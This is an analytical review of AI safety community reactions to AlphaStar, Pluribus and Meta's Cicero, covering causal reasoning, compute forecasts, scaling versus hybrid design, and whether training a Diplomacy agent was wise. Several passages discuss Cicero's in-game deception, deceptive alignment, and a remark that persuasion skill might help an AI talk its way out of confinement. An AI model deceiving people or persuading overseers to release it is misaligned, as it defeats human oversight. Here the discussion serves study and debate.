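The October version of AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, down from 50. That is 264 actions per minute (APM), well within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, though the comparison is rough because the game's own counter gives some actions extra weight. Over the summer, players had shared replays of games they believed were against AlphaStar. Korzekwa saw peaks of up to 380 APM in those replays, and the peaks came outside combat.

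AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster with that limit and a camera to move, so speed can't explain all of its skill. But it no longer beat every professional. A viewer who reviewed its games against other Grandmasters counted an average win rate of about 55%. In November it beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one at a public event, but he played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and two of AlphaStar's wins were narrow. At the same event, a streamer who had worked out its habits beat it seven games to three.

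AlphaStar also kept making strange mistakes. In some of the summer replays, it walled itself into its own base or stuck to a failing plan until it lost. Korzekwa ended his study with two possibilities. Either AI could now plan far ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics, or some tasks that seem to need these abilities don't need much of them.

### The claim that AlphaStar could not reason about causes

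A few days after DeepMind published the October results, the LessWrong user orthonormal argued for the second possibility in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019). RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do.

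1. AlphaStar had learned useful concepts, such as "stay out of this unit's range", in a game with an enormous number of possible situations. orthonormal considered this new and worth celebrating.
2. It had a few solid plans for each race and excellent control of its units, but it showed little creativity and reacted little to its opponents' strategies.
3. The reason was that AlphaStar never thought anything like "if I do X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else". The league did this work for it. Once some agent started to play Y, agents that played X lost, and agents with a better answer replaced them.
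4. This is a costly substitute for thinking, because some agent has to play a strategy before any other can learn to answer it. To explore as many good strategies as people do might take more computation than even DeepMind could afford.
5. AlphaStar therefore had no decent answer to strategies that never came up in its league, and it was bad at changing its plans after scouting.
6. Known kinds of reinforcement learning could never produce real causal reasoning. At great expense, they could produce a program that makes the same moves as one that reasons.

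orthonormal called causal reasoning the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI. If that is right, AlphaStar's success says little about how close AGI is.

The best evidence for the argument came from AlphaStar's play as the Zerg, one of the three races. To play Zerg at a high level, a player has to watch the opponent and adapt over a long game, but AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, which are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. This also hurt AlphaStar's agents for the other races, because they had never practised against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game.

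Another example was building placement, where a single choice hardly matters but the overall layout does. In one game, AlphaStar's new units were trapped behind its own factories. Its race can lift and move buildings, but AlphaStar destroyed one and started rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out. A commenter suspected that the game came from the version that had only imitated people. Another checked the replay files and found that it came from the middle of AlphaStar's later training, and the first commenter admitted overestimating the program.

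Other parts of the argument were too strong. AlphaStar did scout, and members of the project appeared on a StarCraft programme with examples of it looking for particular enemy buildings. They agreed that it was worse at scouting than at other things. orthonormal had also accused DeepMind of giving up while appearing to claim victory, but took this back after the games against Serral and stood by the rest of the argument. In the one game Serral won, AlphaStar kept building units suited to an early attack long after he had moved on to stronger ones.

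### The reply that reasoning is one more computation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked what the argument against reinforcement learning was. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero's policy network, the part of the program that proposes moves. Without search, it plays Go about as well as Fan Hui, a professional whom an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten. It also does well in positions that never came up in training, so it can't just be repeating memorised answers. Christiano asked how this differed from "genuine" causal reasoning.

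Christiano thought causal reasoning was another type of computation, which training could eventually produce through many small improvements. AlphaStar was very expensive to train, yet its policy had only about 80 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He thought the important questions were how large a policy would have to be to compete with a human, and whether it could learn by copying people rather than by trial and error, which would be much slower. His best guess for the size was between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, or roughly 12,500 to 12.5 million times as many as AlphaStar had.

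orthonormal replied that AlphaGo Zero had learned with the help of a search procedure that its designers built in, and that StarCraft has too many possible actions for such a search. Christiano thought the search mostly made training more efficient. He expected that AlphaStar's method, with no search, could produce similar skill at Go with at most 100 times the computation, and he was willing to bet on less than ten times. orthonormal conceded part of this, but expected that a competent general reasoner would take a prohibitive amount of computation without some advance in design.

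AlphaStar can't settle this disagreement, which was over what a policy thousands of times larger would do. Its games show that a policy with 80 million parameters, trained at 2019 prices, copes badly with unfamiliar strategies, and neither of them would have expected otherwise. Later that November, DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned its own model of a game and used it to look ahead. MuZero matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without being told the rules. This showed that a program could learn to predict the consequences of its moves, though people still designed the search that used those predictions.

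Readers drew opposite conclusions about risk from orthonormal's argument. One asked whether it was mildly good news, since the field was less advanced than it looked. Another took it as evidence that AGI was close, because it implied only one important idea was missing. In 2020, some LessWrong readers applied the argument to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. One said the argument had taught them to ask whether each impressive new system shared AlphaStar's failure to reason about causes.

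Nicholas, a contributor to Shah's newsletter, agreed with Christiano that training should be able to produce causal reasoning. But he thought progress on games was becoming a worse guide to progress towards AGI, because most of AlphaStar's new ideas concerned the league, which seemed quite specific to StarCraft. He wanted researchers to work on real-world tasks that are hard to simulate. He also wanted better tools for looking inside trained networks, because people were arguing about AlphaStar's reasoning based on how its games looked.

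### AlphaStar in arguments about timelines

Christiano's question about size became central to forecasts of when AI would transform the economy and society. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide. In the part of her model based on neural networks, the training computation is

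*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the computation the system performs per second of its experience, *H* is how many seconds of experience it needs before it gets a useful signal about its performance, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* and α describe how many such signals a system of a given size needs. Cotra's central estimates were 10¹⁶ operations for *F* and 3 × 10¹⁴ for *P*, nearly four million times AlphaStar's size. Her median for the whole training run was somewhere between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations, depending mostly on *H*. Her parameter count falls inside Christiano's range, but he was a technical adviser on the report, so the agreement isn't independent support.

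AlphaStar played a small part in the forecast. According to a newsletter summary of the report, Cotra treated its final training run as the most expensive in any published paper, at about 10²³ operations and $1 million. She thought unpublished runs might have cost $2 million to $8 million. She used AlphaStar to help establish what labs were already spending, so that she could estimate what they might spend later. Its final training run used eight to 15 orders of magnitude fewer operations than her estimates for a transformative system.

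In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that all computers had magically become a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind would then have built a system using 10³⁵ operations instead of AlphaStar, which used 10²³. He described several systems that researchers could try to build with that much computation, including OmegaStar, a vastly enlarged AlphaStar. He asked readers how likely it was that such systems would transform the world, and said that his own answer strongly supported his views on AI timelines.

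The answer to this question affects forecasts. Suppose someone is 80% confident that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with the methods of 2020, and is sure that 10²³ would not be enough. If they spread the 80% evenly over the 12 factors of ten in between, each adds about 6.7 percentage points. They should then expect a 40% chance of a transformative system by the time training runs reach 10²⁹ operations, even if nobody has a new idea before then.

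Readers who accept orthonormal's last premise would start with a number far below 80%, because they would expect OmegaStar to lack causal reasoning at any size, while those who agree with Christiano would not have that reason for doubt. In the post, Kokotajlo described how the systems would be trained and left readers to judge what they could do, partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. He had hoped that people would reply with specific reasons why OmegaStar would fail. The thought experiment helps show where people disagree, but it is not evidence that an enlarged AlphaStar would work.

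Forecasts like this also depend on how quickly computation grows. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on Astral Codex Ten, reported an analysis using data from 2020 to 2025 that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips.

In *tomasd's shortform*, tomasd observed that people who imagine superintelligence often mention AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which quickly became far better than any human. They seldom mention AlphaStar or the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five, which ended up near the top of human play but not far beyond it. tomasd expected a successor with today's computing power to do much better, and asked whether it would be vastly superhuman.

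Another commenter suggested that StarCraft may leave less room for brilliant strategy than Go, and that this might be a reason to believe the real world is harder to exploit too. AlphaStar's one apparent innovation, building more workers than professionals thought sensible as insurance against raids, gives the idea some support. Players debated in early 2019 whether to copy it, but nearly two years and about 1,000 matches later in a leading Korean league, one follower of the game knew of no professional who had done so for that reason. However, DeepMind stopped well short of the strongest program it could have built, so AlphaStar's level doesn't show how much better than people a program could become.

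### Pluribus

Pluribus seems to have made much less of an impression on people in AI safety, although the evidence for this is indirect. Korzekwa's study of how to compare programs with professionals appeared two months after the poker result and does not mention it. Nobody brought up Pluribus in the long LessWrong discussion of orthonormal's post either. One commenter there wrote that the usual forms of tree search can't work in StarCraft because players can't see everything. Pluribus was the obvious result to discuss in reply, because four months earlier Brown and Sandholm had published a different form of search that did work with hidden cards and six players. It would not have proved the commenter wrong, since StarCraft has far more possible actions than poker.

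The absence of Pluribus from discussions of another game is weak evidence that researchers had little interest in it, and does not show whether newsletters such as the Alignment Newsletter and Import AI covered it when it came out. Interest in Pluribus grew later, when writers on AI deception discussed its bluffs and AlphaStar's feints, and others returned to its use of search.

Pluribus plausibly had a quiet reception because programs had already beaten professionals at two-player poker, and the six-player result came close to when surveyed researchers had expected it. Pluribus also used very little training compute, the measure that many people in AI safety were watching. Roughly guessing that each processor core performed 30 billion operations per second, its 12,400 core-hours come to about 10¹⁸ operations. AlphaStar used nearly 100,000 times as many. Anyone who followed AI through its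 largest training runs would have missed Pluribus, even though it beat elite poker professionals while AlphaStar's October version was still losing to some elite StarCraft professionals.

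## Reactions to Cicero: was it an advance in capability?

Cicero provoked much livelier debate than Pluribus. In the weeks after Meta announced it in November 2022, people on LessWrong and elsewhere argued about how much the result should change anyone's view of AI. Most of those who wrote at length thought it should change little, though they disagreed about why.

No comments on Cicero's capability dated to those weeks have turned up from four well-known alignment researchers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong; Paul Christiano; Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They may have commented on social media, where old posts are hard to search. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after Cicero's announcement, which probably drew attention away from Cicero.

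### A specialised system made of familiar parts

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, found Cicero very impressive but learned little from it about AI in general. Meta had built a complicated system for one game rather than teaching a general-purpose language model to play Diplomacy, and Chan didn't think the system contained any new techniques. He thought people were wrong to be more alarmed by Cicero than by the steady improvement of general models. The result raised his opinion of Meta's team and, slightly, of what small language models could do. He expected someone to achieve the same result within a year or two using a more general model, without all the special parts.

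Another commenter thought the result should matter more to people who had doubted that such a system could work. Many people believed that combining several programs, each excellent at one thing, would not produce a more general program. The commenter saw Cicero as evidence that combining separate models can work, and suggested that AGI might come from several modest techniques that make up for one another's weaknesses.

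Chan replied that Cicero was not a general agent, and that it wasn't clear any of its parts was superhuman. He had expected that combining several techniques would work for many single tasks, given enough effort, because academic robotics teams often build specialised machines that way. By late 2022, people were also chaining calls to OpenAI's language models into programs that could attempt a wide range of tasks. Anyone who wanted to know whether combining parts could produce a general system could study those programs directly, and would then learn almost nothing more from Cicero.

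The commenter answered that language models could connect the other parts of a system, as in SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chooses among a robot's existing skills. That describes SayCan well, but Cicero's language model only wrote messages to fit the planner's moves and did not choose or coordinate anything. Cicero is better evidence for a narrower claim, that separately trained planning and language models can work together well enough to pass as a person. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message from the 40 games indicating that another player believed Cicero was a program, although one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game.

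### Scaling or hand assembly

Branwen, who had expected a result like this since 2020, thought Cicero fitted the scaling hypothesis. He also thought the range of human ability is narrow, so that getting a program from the level of a weak human player to that of a strong one is a short step compared with getting it to play at all. On this view, AI was already most of the way to Cicero once DeepMind had a reasonable program for no-press Diplomacy and GPT-3 could write fluent English. Branwen stressed that the rest had taken only a very small language model and little computation for planning, in what he called a "ramshackle contraption". He expected later versions to be much stronger and more efficient.

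If the range of human ability is narrow, a program that plays like a strong human should soon surpass the best humans. Metaculus's question about superhuman play in full-press Diplomacy was still open almost three years after Cicero, which counts somewhat against this idea, but it is unclear whether any large laboratory tried to build such a program.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher with a background in industry, wasn't surprised by Cicero either, but his expectations weren't based on the scaling hypothesis. Meta's engineers had assembled several specialised networks by hand rather than just adding layers to a single one. Holtman thought he could equally well use Cicero to argue that scaling alone no longer produces much progress and that researchers need to combine different kinds of model.

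Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, is a prominent advocate of that view. Three days after the announcement, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote an essay about Cicero that Communications of the ACM republished. They were impressed that Meta had made such a complicated design work. But the design reminded them more of the hand-built AI of earlier decades than of recent deep learning, because people had put so much structure into it before training. They described parts of it as neurosymbolic, meaning they joined neural networks to explicit symbols, such as the written orders that Cicero linked to its messages. They concluded that machine learning may be most valuable inside highly structured systems.

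Marcus and Davis also doubted that much of the design would carry over to other tasks, or even other versions of Diplomacy. A human player could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with forces that travel by air, but Cicero would probably need retraining almost from scratch. Its designers would have to wait for people to play 125,000 games under the new rules. By contrast, engineers could retrain AlphaZero for a larger Go board with little new human work, since it learns entirely from self-play. However, 125,000 is just the number of games Meta had, and a new version might need fewer.

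Branwen thought arguments like Holtman's could explain any result and so predicted nothing. He argued that engineers can always improve a large model by attaching hand-made parts, so supporters of hybrid systems can always claim the improved version as a victory. A few years later, a larger and simpler system overtakes the hybrid, and the cycle repeats. This is his version of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Branwen would count Cicero as a victory for hybrid systems only if Meta could have built it with the tools of 2015.

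That test is too strict for Marcus and Davis. They never claimed that hand-built structure could replace modern machine learning, only that the two work best together, and a system that needed both is consistent with that. Holtman thought the facts about Cicero fitted both explanations.

Holtman and Branwen then argued about generative adversarial networks, a method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Holtman saw the method as a triumph of putting two components together. Branwen replied that its best results had all taken a great deal of computation, and that when researchers compared designs under equal conditions, the choice of design made little difference to the best scores. Holtman doubted that such comparisons could measure cleverness, since progress may have stayed on a smooth curve only because many researchers kept having clever ideas.

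Their disagreement also affects how people should work on safety. Holtman prefers systems built from separate parts with readable connections, because engineers can test and understand them more easily. Cicero is a modest example, since an engineer can read the intent behind each message and compare it with the words. Branwen thought safety work on such systems would become irrelevant once larger, more capable ones replaced them. He expected large networks to become easier to interpret and more reliable as they grew.

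### What the design details support

Branwen and his opponents cited facts about Cicero's design that can be checked against the published paper and its supplement.

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3, which was two years older, had 175 billion, about 65 times as many. Branwen also pointed out that Cicero's models would have been among the largest ever trained three years earlier. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. But a model that was small by 2022 standards is hard to use as evidence for scaling, unless ordinary language models had already grown past the size that blitz Diplomacy required.

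Branwen's figure of 128 to 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for training is also correct. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the dialogue model on 256 GPUs and a model that predicts moves from conversation on 128. Branwen said Cicero used 80 processor cores and eight GPUs during play, which is a lot for a hobbyist but far less than AlphaGo used in 2016. He first emphasised how little computation the planning used, but later in the argument, replying to Holtman, he called it extremely intensive.

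He argued that the hand-made parts were not very important because the filters removed only 15.5% of messages, but in the live games the nonsense classifiers alone rejected 53%, and the filter for messages that contradicted the intent rejected 18.78%. It is unclear where the 15.5% comes from. It may refer only to the filter that scores messages by their strategic value, which Meta set to act about 15% of the time.

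The number of rejected messages is a crude measure of how much the filters helped. In ten league games played by an earlier version of Cicero, experts labelled 214 of 1,457 messages, or about 15%, as nonsense. At that rate, about 19 of the roughly 128 messages Cicero sent per game would be nonsense. On another small test set, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. If they caught that share while rejecting 53% of all messages, about 5% of the messages that passed would still be nonsense, or seven per game. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests, but a drop from 19 to seven could easily matter, since one absurd message can lose a player an ally.

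Marcus and Davis were right that people built much of Cicero by hand. Diplomacy experts wrote sample opening messages for it to imitate. Engineers blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", because the model tended to invent details about its personal life or problems with the website. They also added a rule that Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn for the first two in-game years. But Marcus and Davis exaggerated when they described the invalid messages used to train the filters as hand-constructed. People chose the kinds of mistake to include, and programs produced the examples, for instance by swapping one place name for another.

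The best evidence on the value of the parts comes from the test in which two experts rated messages in 126 situations.

| What the language model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the intent helped its messages make sense in the game, but giving it the board helped much more. Adding the board required no special reasoning module, because the model read a description of it as text. The share of high-quality messages rose from 29% to 37%, a difference of ten messages out of 126, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

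Holtman's position fits this evidence best. Cicero depended on a language model that nobody could have trained a few years earlier, and Meta's engineers did a lot of work to make it useful. A single general model that played equally well without the extra parts would be much stronger evidence for Branwen's position.

### How much the format helped

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI news, thought Cicero succeeded largely because of the conditions it played under. In *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), he described a pattern he expects from AI breakthroughs, in which an unexpected result looks frightening and then the details show why this version of the problem was easier than it seemed.

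Five minutes of negotiation per turn gives a person very little time to think, plan and talk to six others, but it is plenty for a computer. Mowshowitz thought that doing well in online Diplomacy depends heavily on sending other players detailed messages, and Cicero could write to all six throughout the game. Figures in the supplement support his view. On the website that supplied the training data, the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average.

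People also tend to send short replies, or none, to someone they are about to attack, and experienced players watch for this. Cicero's silence was a much weaker sign of an attack, because the model that determined when it sent messages had no access to its planned moves. In a video that Mowshowitz studied, a human playing Russia against six copies of Cicero got no reply from Austria, feared an attack and broke their agreement by moving first. The war that followed nearly destroyed him. Mowshowitz thought the silence was probably just a bug.

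The league's anonymity mattered because Cicero seldom took revenge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stabbing an ally gains a player one supply centre, but half of human players would retaliate and make that player lose three. The stab then loses half a centre on average, so a cautious player keeps the peace. Stabbing an opponent known to be Cicero gains a full centre, because no retaliation follows. Players in the league couldn't identify Cicero, so their fear of human retaliation protected it, and it avoided the losses that come with taking revenge. Mowshowitz concluded that the hardest part of Diplomacy, which is how to respond to betrayal when others can learn how you respond, "has not yet been touched."

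Noam Brown, who had worked on both Pluribus and Cicero, objected on LessWrong to judging Cicero's exploitability by the video. Meta had designed Cicero for games with anonymous players drawn from a large pool and had evaluated it in such games, while the video was only a demonstration. The objection is fair, but it also confirms that Cicero's design relied on anonymity.

Bakhtin and colleagues had a good reason to keep Cicero's identity secret. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to find the program so that they could attack it. If the league's players had done the same, Cicero's score would have reflected their dislike of playing a machine as well as its skill. The secrecy made the test fairer in that respect, but it also means the result doesn't show how Cicero would do once people had learned its habits.

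The league's games ended after the game year 1908. Mowshowitz thought this helped Cicero because people plan badly for a fixed end and get angry at a late betrayal even when it is the correct move. A commenter who had checked the final turn of the game shown in the video disagreed that Cicero planned well for the end, because several copies of Cicero had missed chances to take a supply centre even though there was no later turn.

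Meta's team largely agreed with Mowshowitz about the time limit. Bakhtin and colleagues thought time pressure was probably one reason Cicero's mistakes did not raise more suspicion, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder for it. Another commenter guessed that Meta had chosen blitz games mainly because the dialogue model could not keep up a coherent conversation for longer.

Some readers returned to the argument over AlphaStar's speed. One compared AlphaStar and Cicero to a robot that wins a footrace because it has wheels and an engine. Another replied that such advantages could be dangerous whether or not the contest was fair. Someone else noted that a future AI could hold separate conversations with everyone who mattered, as Cicero had with six players. The first reader accepted that speed and parallel conversations might matter, but wanted people to argue that directly instead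 of calling these advantages intelligence.

Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind about AI. Some parts of the problem had been easier than he expected and others harder, which mostly cancelled out, though he admitted he had made no prediction beforehand. He sided more with Marcus than with Branwen, because he thought how Meta had built Cicero mattered more than who had predicted it. One of his readers agreed with the LessWrong user Daphne_W that human intelligence is easier to match than it seems, because most people put little thought into most tasks. Unlike some others who held this view, the reader was no more worried about AGI than before, and thought the real test would be tasks with vague goals and slow feedback.

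### The dispute over Cicero's tactics

Zvi Mowshowitz also wrote that Cicero's planning engine was "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". A co-author of the Cicero paper, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, disputed this in the comments on Mowshowitz's newsletter. He or she said that expert players generally considered Cicero's tactics and strategy extremely strong, perhaps expert level, and its dialogue weaker.

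Part of the argument was about one turn in the video. In spring 1904, Cicero, playing France, moved a fleet to the Irish Sea and attacked Belgium. Mowshowitz thought the attack was silly and that France should have shipped an army to London or Wales. The author replied that France needed three armies on the continent to hold off Germany, and then consulted another expert, who thought the attack was good at least some of the time because it took territory from France's main rival. Landing in Wales was also reasonable, but Germany could have helped England into London.

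The author's stronger evidence was a 200-game no-press tournament in January 2022. Diplodocus, a program by the same group, finished first, and one expert called it possibly the best no-press player in existence. The players knew that each game included a bot, and the games had no fixed end date, so Diplodocus lacked two of the advantages Mowshowitz had listed. The author also thought the 1908 limit had hurt Cicero, which was good at endgames. Mowshowitz replied that he was concerned about how a known end date changes the turns before it.

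Mowshowitz said he had played only one tournament game of Diplomacy. He amended his post to mention the tournament, point readers to the author's comments, and acknowledge that his standards might be unfair or his knowledge rusty. The author offered to settle the question with no-press games against the bots and to publish every move.

Diplodocus was a different program playing a game without negotiation, so its victory is only indirect evidence about Cicero. Later research supports the author more directly. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which drew on two dozen games between Cicero and humans, found that Cicero was better at strategy than human players. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it had seen a lot of play and knew which moves to make, but that it struggled to be really convincing.

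Mowshowitz was therefore probably wrong about the tactics, but his points about the format still hold. People also choose worse moves when they have only five minutes, so some of Cicero's tactical advantage in the league may have come from the short time limit. And if Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves, the league result is weaker evidence of an advance in negotiation than Meta's announcement suggested. DeepMind and Meta had been improving programs for the no-press game for years. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* described that game as solved in 2020, although a commenter doubted that any program had reached superhuman play.

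### Strategy, persuasion and training

In December 2022, Erich Grunewald, who said he was not an expert in machine learning, AI safety or Diplomacy, divided the worries about Cicero into three: that it was an advance in strategy, that it was an advance in deception or persuasion, and that it revealed something bad about the culture of AI laboratories. He thought the first two were unfounded, though with low confidence. He was undecided about the third, which was part of a separate argument over whether Meta should have built Cicero at all.

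Unlike Mowshowitz, Grunewald thought Cicero played well. He guessed that it was better at tactics than at least 90% of tournament players and better at strategy than at least 70%. He was less sure how persuasive it was, because he had seen less evidence. But he found no new insight behind these skills. He thought Meta had applied known methods to a game that rewards strategy and persuasion, and that a program trained on such a game will naturally acquire some of both. He thought the link between the planner and the language model, and the way the planner kept close to human habits, might be exceptions, but he leaned towards thinking that neither was an important advance.

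Grunewald's argument depends on what counts as an advance. If an advance requires a new method, Cicero probably wasn't one. But it did show what existing methods can do with enough effort, because no earlier program had played full-press Diplomacy at this level. One of Mowshowitz's readers valued Cicero for this reason, as a striking example of a program combining language, cooperation, bargaining and planning at an above-average human level.

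Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022), a post on a widely read economics blog, took the threat of persuasion more seriously. It argued that, because Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, an AI can do well only by convincing people to act against their own interests, and it called for more investment in alignment. But the game is zero-sum only across all seven players. Two players can both gain by cooperating against a third, and Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero changed a player's mind by proposing moves that helped both. Cicero could therefore do well without tricking its partners, so its score alone is not evidence that it could convince people to act against their own interests.

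Grunewald also considered whether Cicero was a step towards training AI in more realistic simulated worlds. Programs that learn by trial and error need somewhere to practise, and a world in which the other players talk is much more complex than a chessboard. Grunewald would have counted it as an advance if Cicero had practised in such a world, but its self-play games contained no conversations. He thought the next generation of Diplomacy programs might well train in games that did.

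## Reactions to Cicero: should it have been built?

Several people who had learned little from Cicero about the state of AI still thought Meta should not have built it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people should now think of Meta as even more of a bad actor. Gwern Branwen ranked the project among the worse things a researcher could be doing, alongside work on AI that evolves computer code. A LessWrong commenter recalled that days earlier Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had asked on Twitter whether everyone could agree not to train AI to superhuman levels at full-press Diplomacy.

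### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, biologists alter a virus or bacterium to give it a new ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. They want to learn which natural strains could become dangerous and prepare for them. Critics say an accident could release a pathogen that would otherwise never have existed.

One LessWrong commenter thought Cicero resembled this kind of work. The commenter wasn't alarmed by Cicero's abilities and was glad that Meta's team had apparently found no frightening technique that would work elsewhere. But people win at Diplomacy by manipulating and betraying each other, and the commenter thought nobody should deliberately train a model to be good at that.

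Branwen made the same comparison and added that the work had few realistic benefits, because nobody needs a program that plays Diplomacy and the suggested applications, such as advertising auctions, were far-fetched. In his view, biologists keep defending risky experiments even after pathogens have escaped from laboratories and killed people, and he saw the same attitude in AI research. Even so, he wrote that Cicero was far from the most harmful research and that people shouldn't be too hard on its makers.

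Cicero seems to have gained little of the dangerous ability that the comparison assumes it has. It never practised persuasion in self-play, and its strength apparently lay in its moves rather than its messages. A commenter who had watched Meta's video asked why people were alarmed, since the chat logs seemed tame and few people worry about superhuman chess programs. Someone replied that skill at Diplomacy might help an AI persuade people to release it from confinement, but that Cicero was mostly notable for being decent at several things at once.

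The comparison also fails because a pathogen that gets out of a laboratory can infect new hosts and copy itself, while a stolen copy of Cicero can do very little besides write messages about orders on a map of Europe. One commenter argued that Cicero's deception wouldn't carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life, and compared it to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that sometimes rolls a die and attacks despite a peace treaty. The commenter was probably right, and Marcus and Davis made a similar point about Cicero's skill in general.

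However, other people could reuse the method. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Cicero bad news for safety because Meta had shown how to connect a planner to a language model and published the details. The commenter gave a 50% chance that somebody would improve the program's play within a year by adding deception. Teun van der Weij, another forum user, thought a Diplomacy program would be easier to make relevant to the real world than AlphaZero, and worried that rivalry between countries would push people to develop it further.

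The Effective Altruism Forum commenter also gave the main reason to doubt this. Diplomacy has a fixed set of positions and moves and a clear score, which makes it easy to train a planner. Its messages are also short and stick to one subject. Other situations in which a program has to talk to people usually have unclear goals and no list of legal moves. The commenter's best example of a real use was a language tutor that picks exercises to raise a student's test scores.

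Meta proposed something similar, an assistant that could teach someone a skill through a long conversation. Koen Holtman thought the parts of Cicero that explain its current plan could be useful if attached to a planner that wasn't designed to win. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was interested too. It had its own programme to master Diplomacy, according to *Meta’s algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, published by USC ICT, a research institute at the University of Southern California. Branwen's claim that there were few beneficial uses may still be right, since a military programme isn't obviously beneficial. But if he was also right that a student or hobbyist could have done the same by about 2030, abandoning the project would not have delayed this capability for long.

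A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter preferred that people experiment with Diplomacy programs while the technology was immature, fearing that otherwise someone would suddenly apply it once all the pieces were ready. Biologists defend gain-of-function research in much the same way. The argument is stronger for Cicero, because an accident with a program that can only play Diplomacy would do little damage.

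Another commenter thought the project was among the five riskiest directions in AI, arguing that Diplomacy rewards deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. This objection seems to confuse two kinds of deception. A Diplomacy player gains by misleading the other players, but Cicero would have gained nothing in the game by misleading the engineers who trained it.

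### Meta's description of the game

Meta titled its announcement "CICERO: AI That Can Collaborate and Negotiate With You". In it, Meta wrote that Diplomacy requires players to understand other people's motives, make complex plans and persuade people to form alliances. The announcement mentioned competition but not that players lie or break agreements. On its project page, Meta introduced Diplomacy as a game of "building trust, negotiating and cooperating with multiple players", and quoted its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, calling the result a breakthrough for cooperative AI.

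Branwen said Meta had "left out some relevant verbs". Another LessWrong commenter said the frightening part was that Meta could build something like this, describe it in all seriousness in the language of cooperation, and gloss over the deception. This commenter had learned little about the technology but now expected careless companies to find it very easy to justify dangerous projects.

These critics were right about the headlines, but Meta did mention betrayal elsewhere. Meta explained on its website that agreements aren't binding, so players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Bakhtin and colleagues introduced the game in their abstract as involving both cooperation and competition, and they warned in the supplement that players must consider whether others are being honest. Anyone who read past the publicity could find out what kind of game it was, but most people don't read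 that far, and a company knows this when it writes a headline.

Comments from some expert players also support Meta's emphasis. Andrew Goff, a champion who worked on Cicero and so had an interest in the project, has said that lying usually backfires because other players stop trusting the liar. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, said that most elite players avoid lies, partly because their reputations follow them from one tournament to the next, though that reason didn't apply in Cicero's anonymous league. Nolen also said that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless", which Meta's headlines didn't mention.

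The strongest reaction came from a LessWrong commenter who called the news the most depressing thing they had seen in AI, possibly ever, and confirmed about a day later that this was not an exaggeration. They were depressed that Meta had presented the result as something to be proud of, with no regard for the implication that people cooperate mainly "in service of forming alliances to exterminate enemies". The methods hadn't shocked them, since the algorithms were already available.

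The commenter objected to treating a game of conquest as a model of cooperation at all. This differs from Branwen's complaint, and Meta could not have answered it by adding a sentence about betrayal.

The scoring rules partly support this objection. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, one player seldom wins outright, and each player's share of the score in the league was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Suppose two allies finish with 12 centres each and a third player has the other 10. Each ally scores 37%, so both do well without destroying everyone else. But if one ally takes a centre from the other on the last turn, the attacker's score rises to 43% and the victim's drops to 31%. "Exterminate" is too strong a word, but every gain still means a loss for someone else, and allies have a reason to turn on each other at the end.

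Another commenter argued the opposite, that it is a hopeful sign for cooperation if a program does best by cooperating even in a game that pushes players towards destruction. They thought the hard part was making alliances that last and include everyone, which Diplomacy's rules don't allow.

### What Meta's team did about ethics

In an annex on ethics at the start of their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that a conversational program might learn to nudge people towards its own objective. In Cicero's case, they wrote, any manipulation was limited to plans in a board game, but someone could use the same technology to teach a person a skill or to defraud them. Before anyone used it in the real world, they called for more research on safeguards such as methods for detecting machine-written text and rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings.

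Other parts of the annex covered more ordinary harms. The team built filters that caught most abusive messages. They also noticed that Cicero tended to call other players "he". In the games it had learned from, 75% of the pronouns they searched for were masculine and 1% were feminine.

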